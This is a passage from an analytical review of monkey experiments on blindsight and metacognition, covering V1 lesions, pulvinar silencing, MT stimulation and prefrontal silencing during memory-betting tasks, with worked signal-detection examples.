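*Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* (Yoshida, Hafed and Isa, 2017) also gives direct evidence that the monkeys could attend to the affected side. In tests of T and A six to seven months after surgery, an arrow appeared briefly at the centre of the screen, and the spot then appeared on the side it pointed to on 80% of trials. Both monkeys looked at the spot sooner when the arrow had been correct. T could also locate slightly fainter spots in the affected half after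 a correct arrow, when her contrast threshold was 0.58, than after a misleading one, when it was 0.63. In her good half the thresholds were 0.08 and 0.12.

Yoshida and colleagues found signs that an arrow improved a monkey's sensitivity, in addition to any effect it may have had in preparing the monkey to look in one direction. They point to a similar result in G.Y., who responded faster to targets in the blind half of his visual field after an arrow pointed the correct way.

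All of these trials had a spot, so the experiment shows that the monkeys could attend to the affected side when it helped them, though they may not have done so throughout the yes-no task. Still, anyone who blames attention for the missed spots has to explain why the monkeys would have stopped using this ability.

### A feeling that something has happened

Even by the yes-no measure, T and A's sensitivity was well above zero, so they could tell a spot from an empty screen better than chance. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys, by contrast, almost never reported a light in the blind half.

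T's misses seem to have been real decisions. Nearly all of her eye movements began within 350 milliseconds, and only 1.3% came between then and the 700-millisecond deadline. If she had often been slow to decide, more of her movements should have come late.

It is much harder to know what the monkeys experienced when they answered "yes". They may have guessed well without being aware of anything, or they may have had the feeling that something was happening, as G.Y. reported with fast-moving spots. Researchers call this kind of awareness type 2 blindsight, a name unrelated to type 2 d′. Foley and Kentridge, in *Type-2 Blindsight*, describe such residual awareness as an often-overlooked issue, and Phillips regards all blindsight as poor conscious vision.

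Yoshida and Isa say they cannot decide between these possibilities, but they lean towards a complete absence of awareness. G.Y. did better at forced choice than at detection when the stimuli were stationary, but not when they moved, and moving stimuli are the kind that produce the feeling. The monkeys showed the same difference with stationary spots, so by analogy they may have felt nothing.

This long chain of inference is based largely on one patient, and the laboratory later described its monkeys differently. *Protocol for making an animal model of “blindsight” in macaque monkeys* (2022), whose authors include Yoshida and Isa, said that the animals' awareness was impaired, "but not perfectly", and compared them with type 2 patients such as G.Y. The 2015 paper had also compared the monkeys with G.Y., but described his visual experience as completely abolished. Both papers rely on the same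 yes-no result, which fits either description.

Yoshida and Isa speculate that the monkeys lacked confidence in what they detected, just as a patient who had difficulty placing bets seemed to lack confidence. A confidence report such as betting might have helped test this, but they had no bets from the monkeys.

### Searching after the signal

Kato, Zeghbib and colleagues (2021), in *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, studied something closer to confidence without teaching the animals a response for "no". Their two monkeys, U and Tb, had each lost V1 on one side, U about four years earlier and Tb about eight. The monkeys had to search a blank screen with their eyes for a hidden area.

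When a monkey's gaze had rested in the area for 30 milliseconds, a bright rectangle appeared at the left or right edge of the screen. If the monkey kept its gaze in the area for another 200 milliseconds, it received juice two seconds later. In earlier training it had learned that the rectangle meant juice was coming. Once a monkey had learned where the area was, Kato and colleagues moved the area and the monkey searched again.

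The rectangle helped the monkeys learn even when it appeared in the affected half of the visual field. Search times fell significantly in 12 of the 15 sessions that Kato and colleagues analysed in full, compared with all 20 when the rectangle was in the good half. In some blocks the researchers left out the rectangle but still gave the juice, and the monkeys failed to learn where the area was until the rectangle returned. The juice alone came too late to teach them, so they must have been learning from the rectangle in the affected half.

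Kato and colleagues then looked at what the monkeys did between the rectangle and the juice. They reasoned that an animal stops looking for something once it is confident of having found it. When the rectangle appeared in the good half, the monkeys stopped searching and looked away from the hidden area. When it appeared in the affected half, they kept searching in and around the area. In both monkeys, the places they looked at before and after the rectangle appeared were significantly more alike when it was in the affected half.

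The continued searching has an advantage over the yes-no task because nobody had trained the monkeys to do it. Once a monkey had kept its gaze in the area for long enough, the juice came whatever it did next, so it gained nothing by searching further. The searching is also closer to a confidence report, since it suggests the monkey doubted that its search had succeeded. The monkeys seem to have learned from a signal while remaining unsure that they had received it.

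There are less interesting explanations, however. A bright rectangle in the good half might draw the monkey's gaze away from the hidden area simply because it is easy to see. The hidden area's possible locations also differed between the two conditions. When Kato and colleagues used the affected half, they kept the area away from the opposite side of the screen, because otherwise the rectangle might have fallen beyond the region that the lesion had blinded. They accept that the two conditions were not equally difficult, so they do not compare how fast the monkeys learned. The same imbalance could have affected where the monkeys looked after the signal.

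The experiment also lacked a faint rectangle in the good half, the kind of control that made the 2015 result persuasive. A monkey that saw the signal normally but faintly might also keep searching until the juice arrived. Kato and colleagues conclude only that the monkeys were either unaware of the rectangle or unsure that it had appeared. A monkey with a vague feeling that something had happened would have reason to be unsure.

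## Silencing the pulvinar, 2010 to 2024

V1 damage changes both what a monkey can see and what it reports, so researchers have to judge whether it impaired the reports more than the vision. An intervention that changed the reports but not the answers would be easier to interpret. *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization* (Komura, Nikkuni and colleagues, 2013) described such a result after silencing the pulvinar. The experiment concerned confidence in perception, not memory, which later prefrontal experiments addressed.

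### The escape bar

The monkeys sorted each display of moving, coloured dots into one of two categories. Some displays were clear and others ambiguous. In an opt-out version of the task, a monkey could press an escape bar instead of answering, for a small but certain reward.

Komura and colleagues first recorded from neurons in the pulvinar, a visual nucleus. Most of these neurons' responses varied with how ambiguous the display was, not with its category, and were weaker on trials where the monkey chose to escape. This activity could indicate how far to trust a judgement without indicating what the judgement was. It could also be a by-product with no influence on behaviour, which recordings can't rule out.

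The researchers therefore injected muscimol at 22 sites in the pulvinars of two monkeys. The monkeys' accuracy in the categorization task did not change significantly (P > 0.34). In the opt-out task they escaped more often (P < 0.017), but only when the display was in the half of the visual field opposite the injection (the affected side).

As a comparison, the team silenced 16 sites in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the retina to V1. This impaired both categorization and performance in the opt-out task. Accuracy would have stayed the same if the test were too easy or too crude, so the impairment shows that the test could detect a loss of accuracy.

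The two interventions do not show a double dissociation. That would also require a region whose silencing impaired categorization but left escapes unchanged, which is hard to imagine in this task because a monkey that categorizes worse has a good reason to escape more.

### Lower confidence or a higher threshold

Komura and colleagues explained their results with a model in which the same evidence determines both the choice and the confidence. Each display produces an amount of evidence, x, which tends to be positive for one category and negative for the other. The boundary between the categories is at zero. The monkey's choice depends only on which side of the boundary x falls, and its confidence depends on how far from the boundary x is. It escapes when its confidence is below some threshold θ:

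choose A if x > 0, and B if x < 0

escape if |x| < θ

As an invented example, suppose a fairly clear display of category A produces evidence with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The monkey will be right on 84% of trials when it has to answer. With a threshold of 0.5, it will escape on 24% of trials when it has the option. It will escape on 38% of trials if the display is completely ambiguous (an average of 0) and on 6% if the display is very clear (an average of 2).

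Suppose that silencing the pulvinar halves the monkey's confidence but leaves the evidence unchanged. The monkey then escapes when half of |x| is below 0.5, or when |x| is below 1. This happens on 48% of trials with the fairly clear display, twice as often as before. Accuracy in the categorization task stays at 84%, because halving the distance from the boundary doesn't change which side the evidence is on. Komura and colleagues found this pattern.

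Alternatively, confidence could be normal and the monkey more demanding, with its threshold raised from 0.5 to 1. It would again escape whenever |x| is below 1, which happens on 48% of trials. The two explanations predict the same behaviour for every display, so collecting more trials would not distinguish them.

Komura and colleagues preferred the first explanation, lowered confidence, which fits their recordings. The neurons they silenced had been less active when the monkey was about to escape, so removing their activity should have the same effect as low confidence. The restriction to one side also supports this explanation, because if the drug had made the monkeys generally timid, or fonder of small certain rewards, they should have escaped more often wherever the display was. A higher threshold that applied only to the affected side would still fit the data, though it is unclear how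 that would differ in practice from lower confidence about things on that side.

Both explanations treat the change as a bias. In the model, the monkey with halved confidence can still distinguish its better judgements from its worse ones, but trusts all of them less. A loss of metacognitive sensitivity would instead weaken its ability to distinguish them, and could produce just as many escapes. The table continues the invented example. In every row, the monkey would be right on 84% of trials if it had to answer them all.

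| | Escapes | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before silencing | 24% | 91% |
| Confidence halved, or threshold doubled | 48% | 96% |
| Extra escapes made at random | 48% | 91% |
| All escapes made at random | 48% | 84% |

A monkey that has become more cautious gives up its weakest judgements, so the answers it still gives are better than before. In the last row, the monkey's escapes are unrelated to the quality of the evidence, and having the escape bar no longer improves its accuracy. Any of the changes in the three lower rows could produce more escapes with normal categorization. Telling them apart requires measuring accuracy on the trials that the monkey still answered. Even then, phi and meta-d′ cannot be calculated, because an escape leaves no answer to score.

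The experiment did not detect a change in accuracy (P > 0.34), but it may have missed a small loss. If silencing weakened the evidence slightly, so that accuracy fell from 84% to 82%, the model monkey's escapes would rise from 24% to about 26%. A small undetected loss of accuracy could explain a slight increase in escapes, but not a large one.

### Reluctance to choose one side

Petersen, Robinson and Morris linked the pulvinar to spatial attention in *Contributions of the pulvinar to visual spatial attention* (1987), showing that drugs acting on GABA receptors there changed how monkeys performed in an attention task. If silencing the pulvinar makes a monkey neglect one side of space, the monkey might press the escape bar for reasons that have little to do with confidence.

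Melanie Wilke and colleagues found something very like neglect when they silenced the dorsal (upper) part of the pulvinar on one side of monkeys' brains (*Pulvinar inactivation disrupts selection of movement plans*, 2010). The monkeys had severe difficulty selecting targets on the affected side with either their eyes or their hands, and they explored that side less when free to look around. They also misreached when using sight to guide their hands. No blind area or basic motor problem could explain these failures.

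The effect of silencing the lateral pulvinar depends on whether a distractor competes with the target. In an experiment that Robert Desimone and colleagues published in 1990, a monkey used a lever to respond to a coloured target. *Dynamic Computation in Visual Thalamocortical Networks* reports that the silencing reduced accuracy only slightly when the target appeared alone, but much more when the target was on the affected side and a distractor was on the other.

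Wilke, Kagan and Andersen (2013), in *Effects of Pulvinar Inactivation on Spatial Decision-making*, investigated whether monkeys avoid targets on the affected side because they fail to see them. Two monkeys, F and R, kept their eyes on a central point while one or two small squares flashed for a fifth of a second. After a five-second delay, they had to look at where a square had been. When two squares appeared, one on each side, they could choose either. The colour of each square showed how much water it was worth.

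When shown a single square, the monkeys remembered its position about as well as before, although their eyes started moving towards the affected side 13 to 23 milliseconds later. When shown two squares of equal value, they chose the affected side much less often. Monkey F chose it on 42% of trials, down from 78% in control sessions, and Monkey R on 5%, down from 31%.

When the square on the affected side was worth three times as much as the other, the monkeys still usually chose it. F chose it on 79% of trials, compared with 96% in control sessions, and R on 96%, compared with 100%. A monkey has to notice a square's colour to know that it is worth more, so failure to see the squares can't be the main reason for the bias.

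In six control sessions and six drug sessions with monkey F, Wilke and colleagues compared the effect of a larger reward with that of a brighter square. The table gives the share of trials on which F chose the affected side.

| Square on the affected side | Control | Pulvinar silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward as the other | 77% | 33% |
| Three times the reward | 97% | 70% |
| Same brightness as the other | 72% | 22% |
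| Ten times as bright | 90% | 40% |

These numbers fit poorly with an explanation based on confidence. If F avoided the affected side because it was unsure of what it had seen there, a much brighter square should have helped considerably. It helped by 18 percentage points, the same as in the control sessions, while the larger reward helped by 37. Wilke and colleagues conclude that silencing made targets on the affected side less desirable, perhaps because moving towards them took more effort. They caution that they had not matched the two manipulations for strength, and that even the larger reward did not completely remove F's bias, so the monkey may have missed the square on some trials.

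This bias could have produced some of the escapes in the 2013 categorization experiment. To answer, the monkeys had to act on a display on the affected side, but they could get a reward without doing so by choosing the escape bar. A correct answer earned more than an escape, but for an ambiguous display the expected difference may have been small, and a mild reluctance to act on that side would then be enough to make them escape.

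Two differences between the experiments make this less likely. Komura's monkeys answered with their hands, and the response required did not depend on where the display was, so a reluctance to move towards one side would not explain the escapes. There was also no competing display on the other side, and silencing the pulvinar usually has its largest effects when there is one.

A later experiment by Wilke's group makes the second difference look less important than it did in 2013. In Kaduk, Wilke and Kagan (2024), *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit*, two monkeys had to look at a red dot if there was one, or keep their eyes still to report "no target" if the only dots were distractors. Yellow distractors were easy to tell from red. For the difficult distractors, the researchers chose an orange that each monkey could tell from red about 70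 to 80% of the time.

This design separates sensitivity from bias, as yes-no tasks do. If silencing impaired the monkeys' colour vision on the affected side, they should look at fewer red dots and more orange ones there, which would lower d′. If it made them reluctant to choose that side, they should look at fewer dots of either colour there, which would shift the criterion and leave d′ unchanged.

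Each monkey did seven sessions with the drug and seven without. When two identical dots appeared, one on each side, both monkeys chose fewer red dots on the affected side and more on the good side with the drug. They also looked at more orange distractors on the good side. With the orange distractors, d′ on the affected side did not change significantly in either monkey.

In some other conditions, d′ did fall. Kaduk and colleagues attribute most of these cases to a floor effect in false alarms. The monkeys hardly ever looked at yellow dots, so if a monkey became more reluctant to look at dots, its hit rate could drop, but its false alarm rate was already near zero. For example, a hypothetical monkey with 95% hits and 1% false alarms has a d′ of 4.0. If reluctance lowers its hits to 85% without changing its sensitivity, its false alarms should fall to about 0.2%. An experimenter with too few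 trials to measure a rate below 1% would still record 1%, calculate a d′ of 3.4, and wrongly conclude that sensitivity had fallen.

The least convincing case is the second monkey's performance when a red dot appeared opposite an orange one. The monkey's d′ fell on both sides, and its false alarms on the good side rose slightly. Kaduk and colleagues suggest that it had been solving these trials by comparing the two dots, and that neglecting one side disrupted the comparison. This is plausible, since the monkey had been unusually accurate on such trials before, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

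The trials with a single dot are the closest to Komura's experiment. The monkeys also chose dots on the affected side less often in these trials and kept their eyes on the centre instead, even when looking at the dot was the only way to earn a reward. The shift was significant in one monkey, and the other showed a shift in the same direction that was not significant. So the bias can appear without a competing stimulus on the other side, as long as the monkey can do something other than choose the stimulus, and an escape bar also gives it that option.

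Kaduk and colleagues did not collect confidence reports. They think monkeys may avoid the affected side because they are less confident about what is there, or may lose confidence because their criterion has shifted. Adding bets to their task would help distinguish these possibilities. A monkey that is only reluctant to choose things on the affected side should be as confident as usual when it correctly rejects a distractor there. A monkey that has lost confidence in its perception should bet low after rejecting distractors as well as after choosing targets. Komura's task did not allow this comparison because its two categories were equivalent and the monkey could avoid both only by taking the escape option.

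Until someone does such an experiment, the increase in escapes is reasonable evidence that the pulvinar affects how willing a monkey is to rely on what it sees on one side. It is less certain that "confidence" is the best word for this willingness. The recordings support the word, since the neurons' responses varied with ambiguity, but the later experiments found a bias even between unambiguous targets, where confidence should hardly have mattered.

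### When choice and confidence move together

Interfering with an earlier stage of vision has a different effect. In *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* (2014), Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues passed weak electric currents through motion area MT and neighbouring area MST while two monkeys did the moving-dots task. The monkeys were offered the sure target in half the trials.

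Neurons close together in these areas respond most strongly to the same direction of motion. Stimulating them made the monkeys choose that direction more often, as in earlier experiments. Fetsch and colleagues wanted to know how stimulation would affect confidence. The artificial activity might have felt strange or unreliable to the monkeys, in which case they should have taken the sure target more often whenever the current was on.

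On stimulated trials, the monkeys took the sure target less often than usual when the real motion was in the neurons' preferred direction, and more often when it was in the opposite direction. Across 63 sites, the size of the shift in choices correlated strongly with the size of the shift in sure bets (r = 0.87). The monkeys behaved as though the dots themselves had moved differently. They were also still more accurate when they turned down the sure target than when it wasn't offered, so they were still judging the quality of the evidence.

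The model with a boundary predicts this if the current adds to the evidence. Suppose it adds 0.5 in favour of category A. For the fairly clear display of A, the average evidence rises from 1 to 1.5, accuracy rises from 84% to 93%, and escapes fall from 24% to 14%. For an equally clear display of B, the average moves from −1 to −0.5, accuracy falls to 69%, and escapes rise to 34%. Averaged over the two displays, escapes remain at 24%. Changing the evidence therefore shifts both choice and confidence, whereas halving the distance from the boundary changes only confidence. If the model is right, pulvinar silencing must act on something that comes after the evidence, or at least on something the choice does not use.

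Fetsch and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model, in which evidence builds up over time and the monkey takes the sure target when the estimated odds of being right are too low. The model fit the data without assuming that the current changed the monkey's threshold, and letting the threshold change didn't improve the fit enough to justify it. The current did seem to add a little noise. This made the monkeys slightly more confident about the most ambiguous motion, because noise tends to push the evidence away from the neutral point. In the simple model, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2 reduces escapes for a completely ambiguous display from 38% to 32%.

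One monkey was willing to report lower confidence, by taking the sure target more often, when its judgements were worse. At eight sites, a current about ten times as strong, which activates neurons with many different preferences, made this monkey worse at judging direction, and it took the sure target on 49% of trials instead of 45%.

These results came from stimulating neurons, whereas the pulvinar experiment silenced them, which is an obvious objection to comparing the two. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018), from the same laboratory as the stimulation study, describes an experiment that silenced neurons in MT instead. The researchers used a virus to make the neurons sensitive to red light, then used the light to suppress small clusters of them on half the trials. As expected, the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction less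 often, and their sure bets shifted in a similar way. On the trials with the strongest suppression, the effect on choices was like reducing the motion strength (the share of dots moving together) by 2.1 percentage points, and the effect on confidence was like reducing it by 2.9.

There were some hints that confidence and choices could dissociate. The effect on confidence faded sooner than the effect on choices, and for a while it seemed to reverse, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

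The fading of this effect matters more for the pulvinar. In the longer sessions, suppression shifted choices by 3.5 percentage points in the first 500 trials and by a non-significant 0.7 points after that, although the light still suppressed the neurons at least as strongly. Within single trials, the effects appeared only with displays shorter than about 350 milliseconds. The researchers infer that other parts of the brain began to rely on different sources of evidence, at first within a fraction of a second and then more thoroughly over 10 to 40 minutes. They warn against concluding too much when silencing a region has no effect on behaviour.

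That warning applies to the unchanged categorization in Komura's monkeys. Injected drugs usually act for hours, and testing often begins well after the injection. Wilke and colleagues collected their data from 50 minutes after injection, by which time the compensation seen in MT would have been complete. The pulvinar might normally help monkeys to categorize what they see, with other areas taking over when it is silenced. Unchanged accuracy shows only that the monkeys could categorize without the silenced sites. The extra escapes are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because they persisted despite any compensation that took place.

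## Silencing prefrontal areas during memory tests, 2017 and 2018

When a monkey escapes a trial, there is no answer to score. Miyamoto and colleagues avoided this problem by having two monkeys answer a memory question on every trial and then bet on the answer. They silenced two parts of prefrontal cortex in turn and looked for changes in the answers and in the bets.

### The list, the answer and the bet

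The monkeys, E and O, were adult female Japanese macaques. Each of the four pictures on the list appeared for 0.7 seconds. After a delay of 3.5 to 5.5 seconds, the monkey moved a joystick towards a test picture if she recognized it from the list, or towards the "not seen" symbol if she did not. The test picture came from the list on half the trials and was new to that trial on the other half. The monkey received no reward or feedback at this point.

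About four seconds later, the monkey pulled the joystick again, and a pink and a green target appeared. One stood for a high bet and the other for a low bet. They changed sides at random, so the monkey could not prepare the betting movement while answering the memory question. The payoffs differed slightly between the two animals:

| | Monkey E | Monkey O |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high bet | 0.8 ml | 1.1 ml |
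| Right, low bet | 0.6 ml | 0.6 ml |
| Wrong, low bet | 0.5 ml | 0.4 ml |
| Wrong, high bet | Nothing, and a 10-second wait | Nothing, and a 10-second wait |

If we ignore the wait, a high bet earned E more on average only when she had more than a 71% chance of being right. For O the threshold was 44%, less than she could expect from guessing, so without the wait she would have done best to bet high nearly every time. Miyamoto and colleagues had adjusted the reward amounts during training until each monkey chose the two bets about equally often. The number of high bets therefore depends on the rewards as well as on confidence, so it is more useful to check whether the monkeys bet high more often when they were right.

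The monkeys' bets tracked the accuracy of their memory, both for listed pictures and for new ones. Phi and meta-d′, which measure how well bets track accuracy, were both above zero and were correlated across 32 sessions (r = 0.84). The monkeys also remembered the first and last pictures in a list better than the middle ones, as people do. This pattern appeared only on trials where they bet high, which suggests that the bets were related to memory.

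The bets did not depend on how quickly the monkeys had answered, but a sceptic could still doubt that the animals were judging their own accuracy. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* points out that such a gambling task measures how accurate an animal's strategic behaviour is, which may not be the same as explicit reflection on its own mind. A monkey might have learned that the high-bet colour is the better choice when a picture feels very familiar or not familiar at all, and that the other colour is better for anything in between. The bet would then be a second response to the strength of the memory, and the monkey would not need any idea of being right or wrong.

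### Finding the places to silence

Miyamoto and colleagues chose their targets by scanning the monkeys' brains during the task. Using only trials with correct answers, they compared brain activity during the memory question when the monkey later bet high with activity when it later bet low. Most of the differences were in dorsal (upper) prefrontal cortex for listed pictures and towards the back of the parietal lobe for new pictures.

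The monkeys recognized the last picture faster than the earlier ones, which suggested that they retrieved it differently, so the researchers analysed it separately. A site in area 9, near the area's border, was more active before high bets on each of the first three pictures, but not on the last. A site at the front of the supplementary eye field, in area 6, was more active before high bets only on the last picture. Activity at several other sites also differed between high and low bets, but only activity at these two predicted how well the monkeys bet from one session to the next (r = 0.48 for area 9 and 0.38 for area 6).

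The supplementary eye field is named for the eye movements that electrical stimulation produces there, but Miyamoto's monkeys answered with their hands. Earlier recordings by Middlebrooks and Sommer had suggested that neurons in this area have a role in metacognition about perception.

A difference in brain activity between high and low bets is hard to interpret, because a monkey about to bet high is probably expecting more reward as well as feeling more confident. Miyamoto and colleagues replied that two reward-related areas, the ventral tegmental area and the amygdala, responded during the betting stage but not while the monkeys were answering the memory question. They added that a reward signal should look the same for listed and new pictures, whereas the areas they found for listed pictures hardly overlapped with those for new ones. The second argument is quite good, though it doesn't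 rule out a reward signal that depends on the kind of memory.

Attention could also differ, because the monkey had to choose between a picture and a symbol and might have attended more closely to the picture when it was sure of having seen it. The researchers found that betting did not differ significantly between trials where the monkey chose the picture and trials where it chose the symbol. They also examined area 9/46v, which other studies had linked to visual attention, and found a larger difference between high and low bets for the earlier pictures than for the last. They took this as evidence against an explanation based on attention alone, but if anything it seems to support one, since their area 9 site showed the same pattern.

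The third difference is memory strength. Monkeys bet high when they remember a picture well, so a site that was more active before high bets might only hold or retrieve the memory. Researchers can't settle this with scans, but they can by silencing the site, because a monkey that has lost part of its memory should make more mistakes.

### What the injections did

In each session, one monkey did about 60 trials, received muscimol in both hemispheres at one of the two sites, and did about 60 more trials 30 to 90 minutes after the injections. Each site had nine sessions, five with monkey E and four with monkey O. Miyamoto and colleagues subtracted the average change in phi on days without an injection from the change on injection days.

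| | Area 9 silenced | Area 6 silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on the first three pictures | Worse (t = −6.29, P = 0.0014) | No significant change |
| Bets on the last picture | No significant change | Worse (t = −3.52, P = 0.046) |
| Bets on new pictures | No significant change | No significant change |
| Recognition (d′) | No significant change | No significant change |

The two patterns of betting differed significantly (P = 0.007). Eight sessions of saline injections at each site had no detectable effect.

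With nine sessions, a t of −6.29 means that the average fall in phi was about twice its standard deviation across sessions, a very consistent effect. For area 6, the fall was about 1.2 standard deviations, and its P value was only just below the usual threshold. If the test picture was equally likely to come from any place in the list, a block of 60 trials included only seven or eight tests of the last picture, which is very few for estimating phi.

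Monkey E's betting on the last picture also got worse on days without an injection, with phi falling by 0.20 between the two blocks. The subtraction corrects for this decline, which makes the effect of area 6 smaller. Miyamoto and colleagues report that the overall interaction stayed significant when they left the subtraction out. This is a weak check, because they had subtracted the same amounts from the scores for both sites, so the comparison between the sites could not have changed. When the monkeys were analyzed separately, the interaction was significant in O (P = 0.02) but not in E (P = 0.10), although the two monkeys did not differ significantly.

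### Why two sites are better than one

Silencing area 9 impaired the monkeys' bets on the earlier pictures, while silencing area 6 impaired their bets on the last picture but not on the earlier ones. Each effect was significantly larger for that kind of picture than for the other kinds. The area 6 result makes it unlikely that bets on the earlier pictures are simply the easiest to disrupt. If the researchers had silenced only area 9, that explanation would have remained plausible, and silencing a different area or making the monkey drowsy might have had the same effect.

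The double dissociation is also stronger evidence against the reward objection than the scans are. At the betting stage, the monkey sees the same two targets, with the same payoffs, whichever picture it has just judged. If the drug had made the monkey care less about the reward, forget what the colours meant, or pay less attention in general, all its bets should have been worse. If the monkey had attended less only to its memory of the earlier pictures, it should have been worse at recognizing them.

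These results show that bets on earlier and later pictures depend on different prefrontal areas. However, they are not a double dissociation between confidence and performance, because both of the affected measures are of betting. The claim that recognition does not depend on these areas is still based on finding no change in d′.

Nine sessions are too few to rule out a small loss in recognition. A monkey that recognizes 70% of the listed pictures and correctly rejects 70% of the new ones would have a d′ of about 1.05. A block of 60 trials would include about 22 tests of the first three pictures, so chance alone would leave the average change in d′ over nine sessions uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction. Even if the measured change were zero, this monkey's true d′ could have dropped to 0.65, or about 63% correct. For the last picture, the uncertainty is closer to 0.6.

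A loss of this size would also lower phi. If the invented monkey bets ideally, and bets high half the time, a drop from 70% to 63% correct lowers its phi from 0.23 to 0.15. But with 22 trials, phi is so noisy that the loss should be nearly three times easier to detect in d′. Miyamoto and colleagues found a large, consistent change in phi and none in d′, so a hidden loss of memory is a poor explanation for the area 9 result. They also found the double dissociation, somewhat less clearly (P = 0.039), when they subtracted d′ from meta-d′ to allow for differences in recognition.

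Older lesion studies also support the finding that d′ was unchanged. According to Kwok and colleagues, monkeys with damage to a larger region that included lateral area 9 could still recognize objects they had seen recently, but were severely impaired on a version of the task that required them to keep track of their own earlier choices.

The evidence shows only that the monkeys can do the memory tests without the silenced prefrontal area. Testing began at least 30 minutes after the injections, so other areas may have had time to take over, as they seemed to when MT was silenced.

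### Reading out a memory

Miyamoto and colleagues conclude that the two sites read out confidence from memory networks elsewhere in the brain. In the scans, activity at the area 9 site was linked to activity in part of the inferior parietal lobule, and the area 6 site was similarly linked to part of the superior parietal lobule. Both parietal regions had been active when monkeys did a similar recognition test without bets. Three of the researchers later studied a nearby parietal region, and RIKEN (2022) reported that this region combines confidence in a memory with confidence in what the animal currently sees.

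*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* argues that a decision and the confidence in it can naturally dissociate if one brain area reads the evidence for the decision from another. Such a read-out would explain how bets could fail while answers stayed accurate. If it were disrupted, the memory would remain intact and still guide the answer, but it would no longer reach the process that places the bet.

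Silencing these sites impaired the monkeys' bets but spared their answers, so the sites can't be where the monkeys keep the memory they answer from. This rules out one form of the memory-strength objection, but not the sceptic's version, in which the monkey has learned to choose one colour for strong memories and the other for weak ones. Following that rule would also require something in the brain to register the memory's strength, and silencing it would produce the same result. The experiment is good evidence for a separate step between memory and bet, but it doesn't show whether the monkey is judging its own memory or following a learned rule.

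### Betting on new pictures

Silencing areas 9 and 6 had no significant effect on bets about new pictures. In the 2017 scans, area 10 (the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain) had been more active before high bets on new pictures. This made it a candidate for the next test, although the difference was not significant after correction for the number of places tested.

The group followed this up in 2018 with *Reversible Silencing of the Frontopolar Cortex Selectively Impairs Metacognitive Judgment on Non-experience in Primates*. The monkeys again judged whether a picture had been in a set and then bet on their answer. Juntendo University (2018) reported that only activity in area 10, on both sides of the brain, predicted how well they bet on new pictures, while activity in area 9 predicted how well they bet on old ones.

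The researchers then injected muscimol into area 10, with saline as a control. The monkeys' bets became less accurate for new pictures but not for old ones, though the monkeys could still tell the two apart. Silencing area 9 in 2017 had not impaired bets on new pictures, so the two experiments together suggest another double dissociation, between confidence that a picture is old and confidence that it is new.

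This result has an alternative explanation that mostly does not apply to the 2017 result. For a new picture, "not seen" is always right and "seen" is always wrong, and for an old picture the reverse is true. A monkey that only became less willing to bet on the answer "not seen" could therefore appear to have lost its insight into new pictures. The table shows this for an invented monkey that is right on 70% of each kind of picture. After the injection, it bets high 15 percentage points less often after answering "not seen" and 15 points more often after answering "seen".

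| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures: high bets when right | 60% | 45% |
| New pictures: high bets when wrong | 30% | 45% |
| Phi for new pictures | 0.28 | 0 |
| Old pictures: high bets when right | 60% | 75% |
| Old pictures: high bets when wrong | 30% | 15% |
| Phi for old pictures | 0.28 | 0.56 |

A simple preference has reduced the score for new pictures to zero and doubled the score for old ones. If the 2018 scores were calculated separately for each kind of picture, as in 2017, this bias should have made the monkeys bet better on old pictures after the injection. The University of Tokyo's *Neural origins of 'awareness of ignorance'* (2018) describes their judgements about old pictures as preserved, which counts against the bias if "preserved" means that they did not improve. In the 2017 experiment, a bias of this kind should have affected the first three pictures and the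 last one alike, but neither injection had that effect.

The reward objection also arises in another form, because neurons in area 10 respond to reward. Ferrucci, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2025), in *Reward monitoring in the frontopolar cortex of macaques*, recorded from 160 neurons there while two monkeys learned which of two objects in a scene earned a reward. The neurons' activity reflected reward size when the monkey learned the outcome. Once the monkey had learned the reward size for each scene, activity before the choice also distinguished small rewards from larger ones. Silencing such neurons might well disturb a choice between a risky reward and a safe one. It is harder to explain why silencing them would do so only after new pictures, when the same rewards applied to old ones.

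### Knowing that you have not seen something

The 2018 abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Neuroscience and the Awareness of Ignorance*, concludes that area 10 provides "awareness of one's own ignorance". The University of Tokyo compared this with Socrates's remark that he knew he knew nothing. Other scientists have repeated the interpretation, and *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* cites the experiment as evidence that the area helps evaluate one's ignorance.

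The phrase covers two different abilities. A monkey that correctly answers "not seen" and bets high is confident that the picture was absent from the list. Someone who is aware of not knowing an answer, by contrast, should bet low. Silencing area 10 did not impair the monkeys' bets on old pictures, so they could apparently still bet low when they had failed to recognize one. Miyamoto (2023) later used a plainer description that fits the experiment better, in which area 9 reads out confidence in memory and area 10 reads out confidence in novelty.

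The original phrase is still partly justified. A person might become confident that a picture is new by searching memory, finding nothing, and reasoning that anything seen a few seconds ago would have left a trace. That would be a judgement about the limits of one's own memory. Juntendo University relies on this idea in its account when it says that establishing novelty takes a more comprehensive and introspective search. But a monkey could also bet high because the picture feels unfamiliar, and the experiment does not show which it did.

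"Non-experienced" may be too strong a term for the pictures. In 2017, Miyamoto and colleagues used the same 1,000 pictures in every session, showing each in only one trial a day. The monkey had therefore probably seen a "new" picture on many earlier days, and had to judge whether it had just appeared in the list. If the 2018 experiment used pictures in the same way, the monkeys were judging how recently they had seen a picture, rather than whether they had ever seen it.

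Recordings from area 10 give some reason to doubt the more ambitious interpretations. In *Reversed functional gradient in primate prefrontal cortex*, Watanabe, Hirata and Suzuki (2026) compared neurons along the length of the lateral prefrontal cortex while monkeys did six demanding tasks, including learning about new objects and doing two things at once. Signals related to these demands were strongest towards the back of the region and weakest in area 10. Activity in area 10 mostly reflected where the monkey had just directed its response, and its overall level fell during most of the tasks. Watanabe and colleagues also argue that area 10 in monkeys is not a direct equivalent of the much larger human area.

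None of the six tasks involved betting on a memory, so these findings don't contradict the 2018 result. An area can show fairly little activity in most tasks and still be necessary for one. But the findings do make it less likely that area 10 supervises thought in general, so the 2018 experiment supports a narrower claim, that area 10 contributes to bets about whether a picture is new.

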